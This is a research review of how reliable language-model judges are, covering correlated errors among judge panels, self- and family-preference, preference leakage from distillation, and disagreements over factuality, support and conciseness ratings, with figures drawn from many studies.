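Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much shared errors weaken a vote among several judges. The main test, MNLI, had 1,000 items. For each one, the judges decided whether one statement implies a second, contradicts it or leaves it open. One hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct. The nine judges came from seven families: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Their error rates ranged from 28% to 36%.

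Kohli measured how far two judges' errors coincide by scoring each verdict 1 if wrong and 0 if right, then calculating the correlation, φ, between the two judges' scores. Across the 36 pairs of judges, φ averaged 0.391.

The effective number of votes follows from the variance of an average. If *k* votes are independent and each has variance σ², their average has variance σ²/k. If every two votes correlate at φ, the variance is σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. Setting this equal to σ²/n_eff gives the number of independent votes that would be equally noisy:

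n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges with φ = 0.391 provide 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128, or 2.18 effective votes. Five such judges would provide 1.95. Adding more judges at the same φ cannot raise the total above 1/φ, about 2.6.

All nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 items and were right on 290 of them, or 90.9%. Independent judges of the same quality would have been right on about 99.99% of their unanimous verdicts. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), but if their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. They chose the same wrong label on 29 of the 51 and split between the two wrong labels on the rest.

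The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, barely more than the best single judge, the open-weight Qwen3-32B, at 71.8%. In Kohli's simulation, a vote among independent judges with the same individual error patterns was right on 94.0%.

More sophisticated voting methods closed almost none of that gap. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's reliability from the votes alone, did slightly worse than a plain majority, at 70.7%. Weighting judges by their measured accuracy gave 72.2%, and choosing weights to reduce correlated errors gave 72.4%, although both of these used correct labels to set the weights. Across four datasets, Dawid–Skene and accuracy weighting closed at most 11% of the gap. The correlation-based weights closed 20.6% on one dataset but did worse than a plain majority on another. Weights only change how much each vote counts, so they can't produce the right label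 when no judge chose it.

People can reasonably dispute the "correct" labels, though. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 were in the third that people disagreed on most. On 22, the most common human label got less than half the votes. A doubtful label also raises φ, because the judges that read the item in another defensible way are all marked wrong on it.

Kohli repeated the test on RewardBench, SNLI and AlphaNLI. SNLI is a similar set of paired statements, and the task in AlphaNLI is to choose which of two hypotheses is the better explanation.

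| Dataset | φ | Effective votes | Majority vote | Best single judge | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

RewardBench's labels don't come from a split vote on an ambiguous statement, so its result answers part of the objection. But when judges are this accurate, a few wrong labels can make their errors look much more correlated. Suppose each judge appears to be wrong on 7% of the pairs, including 3% where all nine appear wrong only because the label is wrong. Even if their other errors are unrelated, φ will be about 0.41, close to the measured value. There is no evidence that 3% of these labels are wrong, but the replication cannot rule it out.

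The clearer items in the main dataset are better evidence. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the nine judges still provided only 2.67 effective votes. Kohli also drew ten labels per item at random from the human votes. Labels drawn this way can correlate only because some items are more ambiguous than others. The ten labels were worth 5.8 effective votes, which implies a φ of about 0.08. The models' φ was 0.391, so the ambiguity that divides people seems to explain only a small part of it.

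Choosing judges from different companies helped very little. Pairs from the same family had an average φ of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, 0.603. By the formula, consulting both gives an evaluator about 1.25 independent votes. Gemini and the open-weight Llama 4 Scout had the lowest correlation, 0.161, which gives about 1.72 votes.

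### Judges that agree with each other more than with people

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether judges of a different design make different mistakes. It compared three ordinary language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. All the judges applied the same written criteria to material that people had already rated.

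The table covers the seven sets that used graded scales. The figures are weighted kappas, which penalise large differences in rating more than small ones. The "judges" are Jev and the three language models. The last column compares each human rater with the average of the others.

| Material | Judges with one another | Judges with human labels | Raters with other raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner essays (ELLIPSE) | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
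| Dialogue turns (FED) | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Whole dialogues (FED) | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Assistant replies (HelpSteer2) | 0.66 | 0.31 | – |
| Long answers (LFQA) | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Topical-Chat replies (USR) | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| PersonaChat replies (USR) | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels on all seven. This excess is a useful warning sign because unrelated errors would normally produce the opposite. Take two-way verdicts and two judges with accuracy *q*, and let the human labels have accuracy *l*. If all their errors are unrelated, then

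(agreement between judges) − (agreement of a judge with the labels) = (2q − 1)(q − l)

If two judges are each 80% accurate, the labels are 95% accurate, and their mistakes are independent, the judges should agree with each other on 68% of items and with the labels on 77%. If the judges instead agree with each other on 85%, they probably share mistakes. For judges that do better than chance, the only other explanation for agreeing with each other more than with the labels is that they are more accurate than the labels. An evaluator can run this check with two judges and a modest labelled sample, without knowing why the judges agree.

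The raters' agreement with one another helps decide between the two explanations. On the learner essays, the raters agreed with one another far more than the judges did with the labels, so noisy labels are unlikely to be the main cause. The judges all gave high marks less often than people, who placed 36.3% of their ratings in the top two levels. No judge in Jev's comparison placed more than 4.2% there. In four of the other sets, the raters agreed with one another less than the judges did with the labels, so noisy labels could account for some of the excess.

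Rao and Callison-Burch also examined the 12 wrong verdicts in each set that Jev was most confident about, 84 in all. On those items, the three language models gave Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts. The expected rate was 50.3%, based on how often each model gives that answer on other items with the same criterion and human label, so it already allows for a shared tendency to mark low. On the Decider's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong answer 86.5% of the time, against an expected 47.9%. Some of these "errors" may be defensible judgments, since in the sets with several raters per item, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed.

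### Hard questions and faulty answer keys

People who have never met also miss the same hard exam questions. The chance baselines of Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues leave this out, because they treat all questions as equally hard and all wrong options as equally tempting. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the same kind of leaderboard data with a method from educational testing:

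P(model *j* is right on item *i*) = Φ(a_i θ_j + d_i)

Here θ_j is the model's ability, d_i sets how easy the item is, and a_i is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ turns the result into a probability. Each item in this analysis is one answer option rather than a whole question, so the method can also account for a wrong option that most models tend to choose. With this adjustment, most of the excess correlation on Helm disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative.

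But the method estimates difficulty from the models' own answers, so a blind spot shared by every model makes a question look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation among them was indistinguishable from noise, and it returned as they added models from other companies. They also prove that a flexible enough description of the items can explain away any pattern of agreement. On Helm, they could not tell whether difficulty or shared behaviour accounted for the agreement. On the Hugging Face data, the models formed two clusters that matched who had made them rather than their accuracy or strongest subjects. Jo and colleagues take this as evidence that some of the shared behaviour is real.

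Kohli avoided the circularity by measuring an item's difficulty by how much people disagreed about it. On MNLI, difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between the actual vote and the prediction that assumes independence, or 13.5% with finer difficulty levels. But this measure can miss difficulty that models share, since an item that is easy for people may be hard for every language model. Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions.

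A faulty answer key can also make models appear to share mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, that all 37 models it tested got wrong. On one of these questions, every model chose the same "wrong" option, and on six others, 36 models did. The paper traces such agreement to flaws in the test. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), by contrast, faulty keys mattered little. Fifteen small models estimated quantities, and their errors correlated at 0.827 on average, or about 0.65 with less weight on a few enormous errors. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%.

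Hard questions and common training both raise the covariance *c* in the agreement formula, so an evaluator who only needs to correct an agreement rate for shared errors doesn't have to know which caused them. The cause matters when choosing another judge, because a judge with different training may avoid errors that come from common training but will still struggle with questions that are hard for every model.

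### Training on another model's outputs

Developers often train a model on text written by a stronger model, and this is the cause with the clearest experimental evidence. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of training using GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B, which each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. The three original models then judged the smaller models' replies to new questions.

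Their leakage score measures how much two judges favour their own students. If GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The score is the mean of this excess for the two judges. It was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral students. It was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama. Because the score only detects differences between judges, this could mean that neither favours its own student or that the two have similar preferences.

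The researchers then varied the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data, using GPT-4o, Gemini and Mistral students:

| Source of the student's training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3–22.3% |
| Another model from the judge's series | 8.9% |
| A model from the same family but a different series | 2.8% |

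The preference was almost as strong in a student that had learned from the judge only indirectly. It also grew with the share of model-written text in the training data, with no safe threshold. The score fell to 5.2% when the students learned from the larger models' choices between pairs of answers instead of from their written answers.

Much of the effect seems to come from style. When the researchers had another model rewrite the students' answers to remove the style but keep the content, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting lowered it to 9.8%. Leakage was weakest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and stronger on writing and programming.

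Open-weight judges that learned from GPT-4's outputs may well share its preferences for the same reason. The experiment doesn't test this directly, because the students wrote answers rather than judging them. It shows that training a student on another model's text can make that model more likely to prefer the student's answers, but not that the student will repeat the other model's factual mistakes.

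### Self-preference and family preference

Another proposed cause is that a model recognises its own writing and favours it. Many tests of this ask a model to choose between its own wrong answer and another model's correct one, and count a vote for its own answer as bias. But a model that couldn't solve the problem may also be unable to tell which answer is correct.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) separated the two explanations by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge votes for that answer just as often, authorship does not explain the vote. On average, the judge's uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, and about half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance. On reading-comprehension questions, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own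 wrong answers an average probability of 30.0%, 6.5 points less than it gave other models' wrong answers. Gemma-2-9B still favoured its own answers to general instructions by 22.9 points, but that result itself depends on model judges, because a panel of three other language models decided which answer was worse.

A smaller preference for models of the same family remains after similar controls. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compare one another's answers, with no judge assessing its own. Comparing how each judge treated its own family and the others made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi unbiased, mostly because Qwen's answers were better. The researchers therefore held the answering family fixed and changed the judge. For example, Gemma's answers won 54.3% support from the Gemma judge and an average of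 45.9% from the other three. All four families received more support from their own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 points, and accounting for human judgments of quality did not reduce the difference.

Familiarity may explain much of this preference, even if judges don't recognize who wrote an answer. Each token in answers from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to the judge as in other families' answers, and accounting for predictability reduced the family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues describe this as an association, not proof of a cause. Consistent with this explanation, judges in the leakage experiment were no better than chance at identifying their own students' answers. The answers did contain detectable differences, since a small classifier trained for the task could tell the three kinds of student apart 82.4% of the time.

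Proprietary judges also show some preference for their own model families. In *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were modestly less likely to mark responses from their own family as unacceptable. The analysis adjusted for each judge's strictness and each model's overall quality. But family preference cannot explain most of the agreement in Kohli's study, because those judges classified statements that no model on the panel had written.

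### Shared instructions and shared training data

Judges that receive the same instructions can also make the same mistake because the instructions are incomplete. The default to full marks in Verma and colleagues' prompt made judges agree more without making them more accurate. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that something similar may have happened with their graded scales. The human raters had each benchmark's own instructions, while the judges had only a rewritten list of criteria, which may have left out conventions that the raters followed. The Decider doesn't fit this explanation well, because it was almost as accurate as the human raters when it used the same list of criteria to rate the learner essays on a numerical scale.

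Rewording the prompt did not make Kohli's judges more independent. The effective number of votes stayed between 2.15 and 2.18 when he changed the wording, reversed the order of the labels or made the outputs more random. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. One badly worded prompt therefore probably didn't cause their shared mistakes. The judges may still have interpreted the task in the same way, because all nine received the same instructions each time and had to use the same three labels.

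Shared training data plausibly explains much of what remains, since developers draw on similar text from the web. The evidence is indirect and includes the strong correlations between models from different companies and the clusters in the Hugging Face data. But makers of proprietary models rarely disclose their training data, so researchers can't check whether two models that share a mistake learned it from the same source. Rao and Callison-Burch list literal reading of the criteria, unstated conventions, shared training, reluctance to give top marks and disagreement among raters as possible causes of their results, and say they can't separate these causes with their data.

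The leakage study could isolate one cause because its researchers chose what each student model learned from. To isolate the effect of training data as a whole, researchers would have to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable. Goel and colleagues describe this as an open problem.

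## What does partial agreement between oracles mean for factuality, and what for conciseness?

Comparing two oracles' verdicts reveals where they disagree, but not the mistakes they share. What a disagreement means depends on the criterion. Suppose a GPT model and a Gemini model each pass or fail 100 answers and give the same verdict on 80. If they were checking whether each answer names the right capital city, one of them is wrong about each of the other 20. If they were checking conciseness, they may have disagreed on those 20 because they applied different but sensible standards.

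In the factual case, the 20 disagreements limit how good the oracles can be. Between them they make at least 20 mistakes, so if their accuracies are *a*₁ and *a*₂ and their agreement is *A*,

(a₁ + a₂) / 2 ≤ (1 + A) / 2

If two oracles agree on 80% of items, their average accuracy is at most 90%. It is 90% only if they are never both wrong, and it drops by one percentage point for every 1% of items that both get wrong.

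When two oracles disagree about conciseness, neither is necessarily wrong unless the evaluator has defined what counts as concise. An oracle that allows two sentences of background and one that allows none can disagree on 20 of 100 answers even if each applies its own rule correctly. Their 80% agreement then measures how often the two rules give the same verdict on those 100 answers. More capable oracles would not necessarily agree more, because the evaluator would still have to choose a rule.

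### True, or supported by the text?

"Factual" commonly means either accurate to a supplied document or accurate to the wider world, and *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates the two. Suppose a report says that a company opened in 1987, when it opened in 1978. A summary that repeats 1987 is supported by the report but false. If the prompt only asks whether the summary is factually correct, two oracles could disagree about it while each applies one meaning consistently. They could also disagree about a summary that says 1978, which is true but unsupported.

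Once the evaluator has fixed the meaning and stated the claim precisely, two contradictory verdicts cannot both be right. One oracle may have made a mistake, as GPT-4 did when it added up the bookstore subtotals, or it may lack the relevant information. The two may also have differed on what the claim includes. "The bridge opened in 1932 and was then the longest in the world" contains two claims, so an oracle that checks only the date can pass an answer that an oracle that checks both fails.

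### Can the judge answer the question itself?

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how much missing knowledge affects a judge. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 responses. Three people marked each response correct, incorrect or not sure, and the researchers dropped the 14% without a clear consensus.

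Five of the six models then judged the responses, one at a time or in pairs of one correct and one incorrect response. Because the experts had also marked each judge's own answers, Krumdick and colleagues could separate the questions a judge had answered correctly from those it had not. The table gives Cohen's kappa between GPT-4o and the experts.

| Reference answer in the prompt | Pairs, GPT-4o had answered correctly | Pairs, GPT-4o had answered incorrectly | Single responses, answered correctly | Single responses, answered incorrectly |
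|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Correct answer written by a person | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

Without a reference, GPT-4o judged pairs of answers fairly well on questions it could answer and poorly on the rest. Using its own wrong answer as the reference made its judgments worse. A correct reference raised kappa on the questions it missed from 0.30 to 0.83, so although those questions may have been harder to judge, that can't be the main reason it did poorly on them.

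In one finance question, a company leases telephones for two years from April 2023. It pays $3,000 at the start of the lease and $9,000 at the end of each year. Accounting rules allow a simplified treatment for low-value items, which spreads the $21,000 evenly over the two years, so the expense for the nine months of 2023 is $7,875. A judge that lacks knowledge of this treatment may reject the answer even if its accounting is otherwise careful and sensible. If another judge accepts the answer, they disagree because of that gap in knowledge, and they cannot both be right.

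GPT-4o answered about 70% of the 200 questions correctly. An evaluator who used it as an oracle without reference answers would get unreliable verdicts on the other 30%, and an average agreement rate would not show which questions those were. Newer models can presumably answer more of them, but every model has questions it can't answer.

References help only if they are correct. Krumdick and colleagues tested several kinds of reference on the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Averaged over the judges, kappa was 0.69 with human references, 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that people had verified, and 0.46 with no reference. It was 0.50 with an unrelated reference, taken from a different question, but only 0.21 with human references that the researchers had edited to be wrong. They also checked the 40 GPT-4 reference answers that came with the MT-Bench questions and found a wrong result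 or invalid reasoning in 15. Two oracles given the same faulty reference could agree on most responses and both be wrong.

Missing knowledge does more damage when a model guesses instead of admitting that it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess on a test of factual questions. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

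These models were answering questions, and they may not behave the same way as judges. If they do, a confident verdict from GPT-6.2 Astra on an obscure fact would deserve less weight than its tone suggests. But most judge prompts require a verdict, so a model that would normally decline to answer has to guess too. The difference between the models might show up only if the prompt allowed "cannot tell" as a verdict.

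### Does "supported" mean correct or complete?

Oracles need much less outside knowledge when they are given a reference text, but they can still disagree about what counts as support. For example, an answer can make only true claims and still omit half of what the reference says. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested how a judge's instructions affect its ratings of such answers.

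The judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and labelled the candidate as supported, partially supported or unsupported. Zhang wrote four versions of the instructions. Two were atomic, meaning that the judge breaks a text into separate claims and checks each one. The first breaks up the candidate to see whether the reference backs each claim, and the second breaks up the reference to see whether the candidate covers each claim. The third version, called bidirectional, does both. In the fourth, called holistic, the judge considers the whole answer against a list of qualities that includes completeness.

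The labels came from how Zhang built the candidates. Each of three datasets supplied 200 questions, with two candidates per question. On ASQA, whose ambiguous questions have several valid answers, one candidate copied the reference and the other gave only the first half of the answers. On TruthfulQA, the second candidate was a false statement, typically a common misconception.

| What the judge breaks into claims | ASQA, Claude Opus 4.6 | ASQA, GPT-4.1 | ASQA, Gemini Flash Lite | TruthfulQA, range over the three |
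|---|---|---|---|---|
| The candidate | 77.8% | 56.5% | 55.0% | 96.3–97.8% |
| Nothing (holistic) | 85.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% | 93.0–97.0% |
| The reference | 97.5% | 93.3% | 86.8% | 95.5–98.5% |
| Both | 90.0% | 80.3% | 75.5% | 96.8–98.0% |

All four versions caught most of the misconceptions but differed widely on incomplete answers. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of the half answers as partial when it broke up the candidate and 87% when it broke up the reference. Its verdict therefore changed on at least 71% of those answers just because its instructions changed. In a smaller test, adding the word "completeness" to the candidate-based instructions did not close the gap with the holistic judge.

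Whether these contradictions are mistakes depends on what the evaluator wants "supported" to mean. Zhang labelled 60 of the candidates by hand and was more lenient toward incomplete answers. For a question about the 13th Amendment, for example, Zhang accepted the correct ratification date alone, although the reference also covered the amendment's passage. By the original labels, Gemini Flash Lite was right on 55 of the 60 when it broke up the reference and 48 when it broke up the candidate. By Zhang's labels, it was right on 52 and 55, respectively. Changing what the label means can therefore reverse the ranking of two judges, even when their verdicts stay the same. These results can't show which version is better in general, because the differences are small and the new labels come from one person.

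Factual criteria depend partly on conventions too, but an evaluator can remove most of them by asking a more precise question. "Does the reference back every claim in the answer?" and "Does the answer cover every claim in the reference?" have much clearer right answers than "Is the answer supported?"

### How FACTS Grounding combines its oracles

FACTS Grounding, a leaderboard from Google DeepMind and other Google teams, tests whether models can write long answers based only on a supplied document. A response passes if the document supports every claim that needs support. The first version had 1,719 prompts and used Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges. A model's score was the percentage of its responses that each judge passed, averaged over the three judges. Jacovi and colleagues used judges from three companies because models tend to favour their own outputs, and they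 measured this preference at 3.23% on average.

The judges often gave very different scores to the same responses. On the private half of the prompts, Gemini passed 75.1% of the responses by OpenAI's o1-mini, while Claude passed 64.6% and GPT-4o passed 51.3%, so Gemini and GPT-4o must have disagreed on at least 23.8% of those responses.

An earlier test against human labels helps explain the gap. With the prompts that Jacovi and colleagues chose for the leaderboard, GPT-4o was stricter than Gemini. It accepted 32% of the responses that people had labelled as unsupported, while Gemini accepted 56%. But GPT-4o also wrongly rejected 17% of the supported responses, compared with 5% for Gemini.

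*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a second version with two newer judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its researchers tested them on 320 responses with human labels, 252 supported and 68 unsupported. The published rates imply these counts:

| | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that match the human label | 229 (71.6%) | 243 (75.9%) |
| Supported responses it rejected | 69 | 42 |
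| Unsupported responses it accepted | 22 | 35 |

A judge that accepted everything would have matched 78.8% of the labels, more than either model did, but it would have found no unsupported claims. The researchers therefore chose their judges by a measure that gives the two labels equal weight.

Together the two judges made 168 mistakes. If they agreed on 80% of the 320 responses, they would disagree on 64, and one judge would be wrong each time. The other 104 mistakes would fall on 52 responses that both judged wrongly. An evaluator who trusted every shared verdict would therefore be wrong on 52 of 256 responses, or about one in five.

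Averaging the judges' verdicts doesn't settle split responses either. When one of two judges accepts a response and the other rejects it, the response adds half a point to the model's score, although it either meets the standard or doesn't. The average can still be a useful score for a whole model, but evaluators have to decide separately how to treat the split responses.

Judges have improved on this kind of task. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Judges?*, Fu, Laskar and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 score how faithful news summaries were to their articles. Neither model's scores correlated above 0.1 with human labels of factual errors, after adjustment for differences between datasets and summarising systems. The study used a different measure and different texts, so its results can't be compared directly with the figures for GPT-5.

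### One answer, scored 4 and 2 for conciseness

A user asks how long to boil an egg. A model replies: "About ten minutes for a hard yolk, or six for a soft one. Start timing when the water boils. Cool the egg in cold water afterwards, which stops it cooking and makes it easier to peel." One oracle scores this answer 4 out of 5 for conciseness, and another scores it 2. There are at least three possible explanations for the difference.

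One oracle may penalize wordiness more heavily than the other. Both may mark the last sentence of an answer as unnecessary, but one takes off one point for it and the other takes off three. In that case, the stricter oracle should also give lower scores to other wordy answers, but the two should still rank the answers in much the same order.

The two oracles may be judging the answer for different readers. Every sentence is useful to someone who has never boiled an egg, but 13 of the 36 words would be enough for a cook who has forgotten the cooking time. If so, the oracles would also rank some answers differently, and describing the reader in the prompt should narrow the gap between them.

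A third possibility is that the oracle that gave a 4 favors longer answers. An evaluator can test this by adding an empty sentence to the answer, such as "Eggs are a popular breakfast food." If the score doesn't fall, the oracle isn't measuring conciseness. The other oracle could instead be marking down every extra word, including useful ones.

The scores differ by 2 in all three cases, but only a length bias is a mistake by any reasonable definition. This bias is more harmful for conciseness than for most criteria, because it favors long answers when the score is supposed to reward concise ones. If both oracles share the bias, they will agree that padded answers are concise.

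If the evaluator specifies that the reader is an experienced cook and that the answer may have at most 20 words, the egg answer clearly fails, and a program can verify this by counting the words. The 20-word limit is still a choice, and a different limit might be reasonable for a cookery website for beginners.

### What evidence is there on conciseness?

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* includes conciseness ratings from three people for each of 1,163 short descriptions of computer code. The paper measures the raters' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like kappa but can handle more than two raters. Alpha was 0.52 for conciseness and 0.75 for content adequacy, which is how well the description covers the code.

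The three raters gave identical scores more often for conciseness than for content adequacy, even though alpha is lower for conciseness. All three gave the same conciseness score to 64% of the descriptions of Java code and 43% of those of Python code, compared with 51% and 32% for content adequacy. Alpha is probably lower because most descriptions received similar conciseness scores, which reduces alpha just as it reduces kappa. The paper argues that a single true rating may not exist for subjective criteria such as conciseness. The low alpha is consistent with that argument but doesn't prove it.

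No one seems to have published a figure for how well a GPT judge and a Gemini judge agree on conciseness alone. The closest is from *RobustMAD* (2026), which tests whether small models can describe defects in photographs of industrial products. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 7,380 responses from one model on several five-point scales. One of them, "Style and clarity", covers conciseness, a 50-word limit, clear structure and a few formatting rules. The kappas in the table are weighted.

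| Criterion | Kappa between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|
| Technical accuracy | 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.89 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.83 |
| Style and clarity | 0.17 |
| Overall score | 0.88 |

The two judges' average style scores were almost identical, at 4.9 for GPT-5 and 4.9 or 5.0 for Gemini in every category of question, even though the gap looks very large. If nearly all the scores below 5 were 4s, the judges gave the same style score to roughly 80% of the responses or more. They mostly disagreed about which few responses deserved less than full marks. *RobustMAD* similarly explains that Gemini gave almost everything a 5 while GPT-5 occasionally gave a 4.

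The high kappa for technical accuracy also comes from giving both judges a correct answer that people had checked, the photograph and detailed scoring rules. It shows that the two models compare a response with the same reference in much the same way, but not that they would agree as well if they had to recognise a defect by themselves.

### Does a more detailed rubric fix the standard?

If oracles disagree because they have different standards, it makes sense to write the standard into the prompt. In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues tested prompts with different levels of detail on 34 criteria from eight datasets with human ratings. GPT-4 Turbo's average correlation with those ratings was 0.414 when the prompt asked only about general quality. Naming the criterion raised it to 0.468, and adding a definition and a description of each score raised it only to 0.469.

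The full rubric barely changed GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with people, apparently because the model already had an interpretation of each criterion. That is convenient if the interpretation matches the evaluator's, but a careful rubric may not be enough to correct it if it doesn't. The average also obscures differences between models. With the full rubric, agreement with people rose from 0.294 to 0.352 for the small open-weight Llama 3 8B but fell from 0.367 to 0.334 for Phi-3 Medium.

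Clearer wording can also increase agreement between judges without increasing their agreement with people. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) rewrote the parts of rubrics that judges had disagreed about. Agreement among the judges rose, but their agreement with human ratings showed no detectable change. Rewriting parts that were not in dispute barely affected agreement among the judges but produced slightly better agreement with people, though the difference could be due to chance. Two oracles might therefore agree on a word limit that the intended readers would find too short, so the evaluator has to get the standard for conciseness from those readers.

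### The same judge against two groups of people

Human ratings don't always supply a single standard either. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reanalysed SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries that 16 systems wrote for 100 articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary from 1 to 5, following the same instructions. The judge was the open-weight Qwen2.5-32B. The table gives correlations between average scores, except in the last column, which compares each crowdworker with the other four.

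| Quality | Judge and experts | Judge and crowdworkers | Experts and crowdworkers | One crowdworker and the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

Qwen would look like a reasonably good judge if a paper reported only the expert ratings, and worthless if it reported only the crowdworkers' ratings. The crowdworkers agreed well with one another, so they were not answering at random. But their ratings depended partly on which article was being summarized and hardly at all on which system wrote the summary, so they could not be used to rank the systems.

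Qwen's weakness as a judge does not explain its low correlation with the crowdworkers, because the experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than Qwen did. When Narayanan tried six versions of Qwen, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.06. The cause of the split between the two groups is unknown, but it may be due as much to the rating procedure as to the people, since only the experts had a second round in which they could see one another's scores.

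SummEval has no ratings for conciseness, so these figures don't measure it. They do include consistency, which means factual agreement with the article, and the two groups were as far apart on it as on the other qualities. So even when a question has a right answer, people's ratings may not reflect it. But an evaluator can settle a dispute about consistency by checking each claim in the summary against the article, whereas settling one about fluency would first require deciding whose opinion counts.

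Qwen's scores also varied with summary length. Differences between systems accounted for 39.5% of the variation in its scores before the effect of length was removed and 36.9% after, so length bias seems to explain little of Qwen's ability to tell the systems apart on these four qualities. For conciseness, length is part of the criterion, so the same correction could remove some of what the judge was supposed to measure.

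### Relevance, informativeness and coherence

Some criteria, such as relevance and coherence, have clear failures but also many cases on which reasonable people differ. An answer about train times is irrelevant to a question about fares, but readers may disagree about whether a sentence on discounts is relevant. A text that contradicts itself is incoherent, but two editors may prefer different orders for the same paragraphs.

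In one of FACTS Grounding's examples of a clear failure in informativeness, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the response says that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The response is short and supported by the document, but it gives no reasons. Such evasive responses could earn a high score for factual support, so the leaderboard disqualifies them. In the first version, it did so only if all three judges rejected the response, which limited disqualification to cases that are hard to dispute. The rule lowered the models' scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

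A criterion's name alone doesn't show how much room for judgment it leaves. The two judges in *RobustMAD* agreed closely on comprehensiveness, which sounds open-ended, but the prompt spells out what a complete answer needs, such as the type of defect and its location. The material being judged can also matter a lot. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports correlations with human ratings of coherence of 0.57 for GPT-4o and 0.54 for Gemini 2.5 Flash on one dataset, but only 0.27 and 0.23 on Topical-Chat, a set of conversations. The correlations differed by about 0.3 between datasets and by at most 0.04 between judges.

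Similar differences appear in safety evaluations. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found relatively high agreement on whether a model had refused a violent request, which a judge can see directly in the reply. Agreement was particularly weak on cultural sensitivity and varied with the language.

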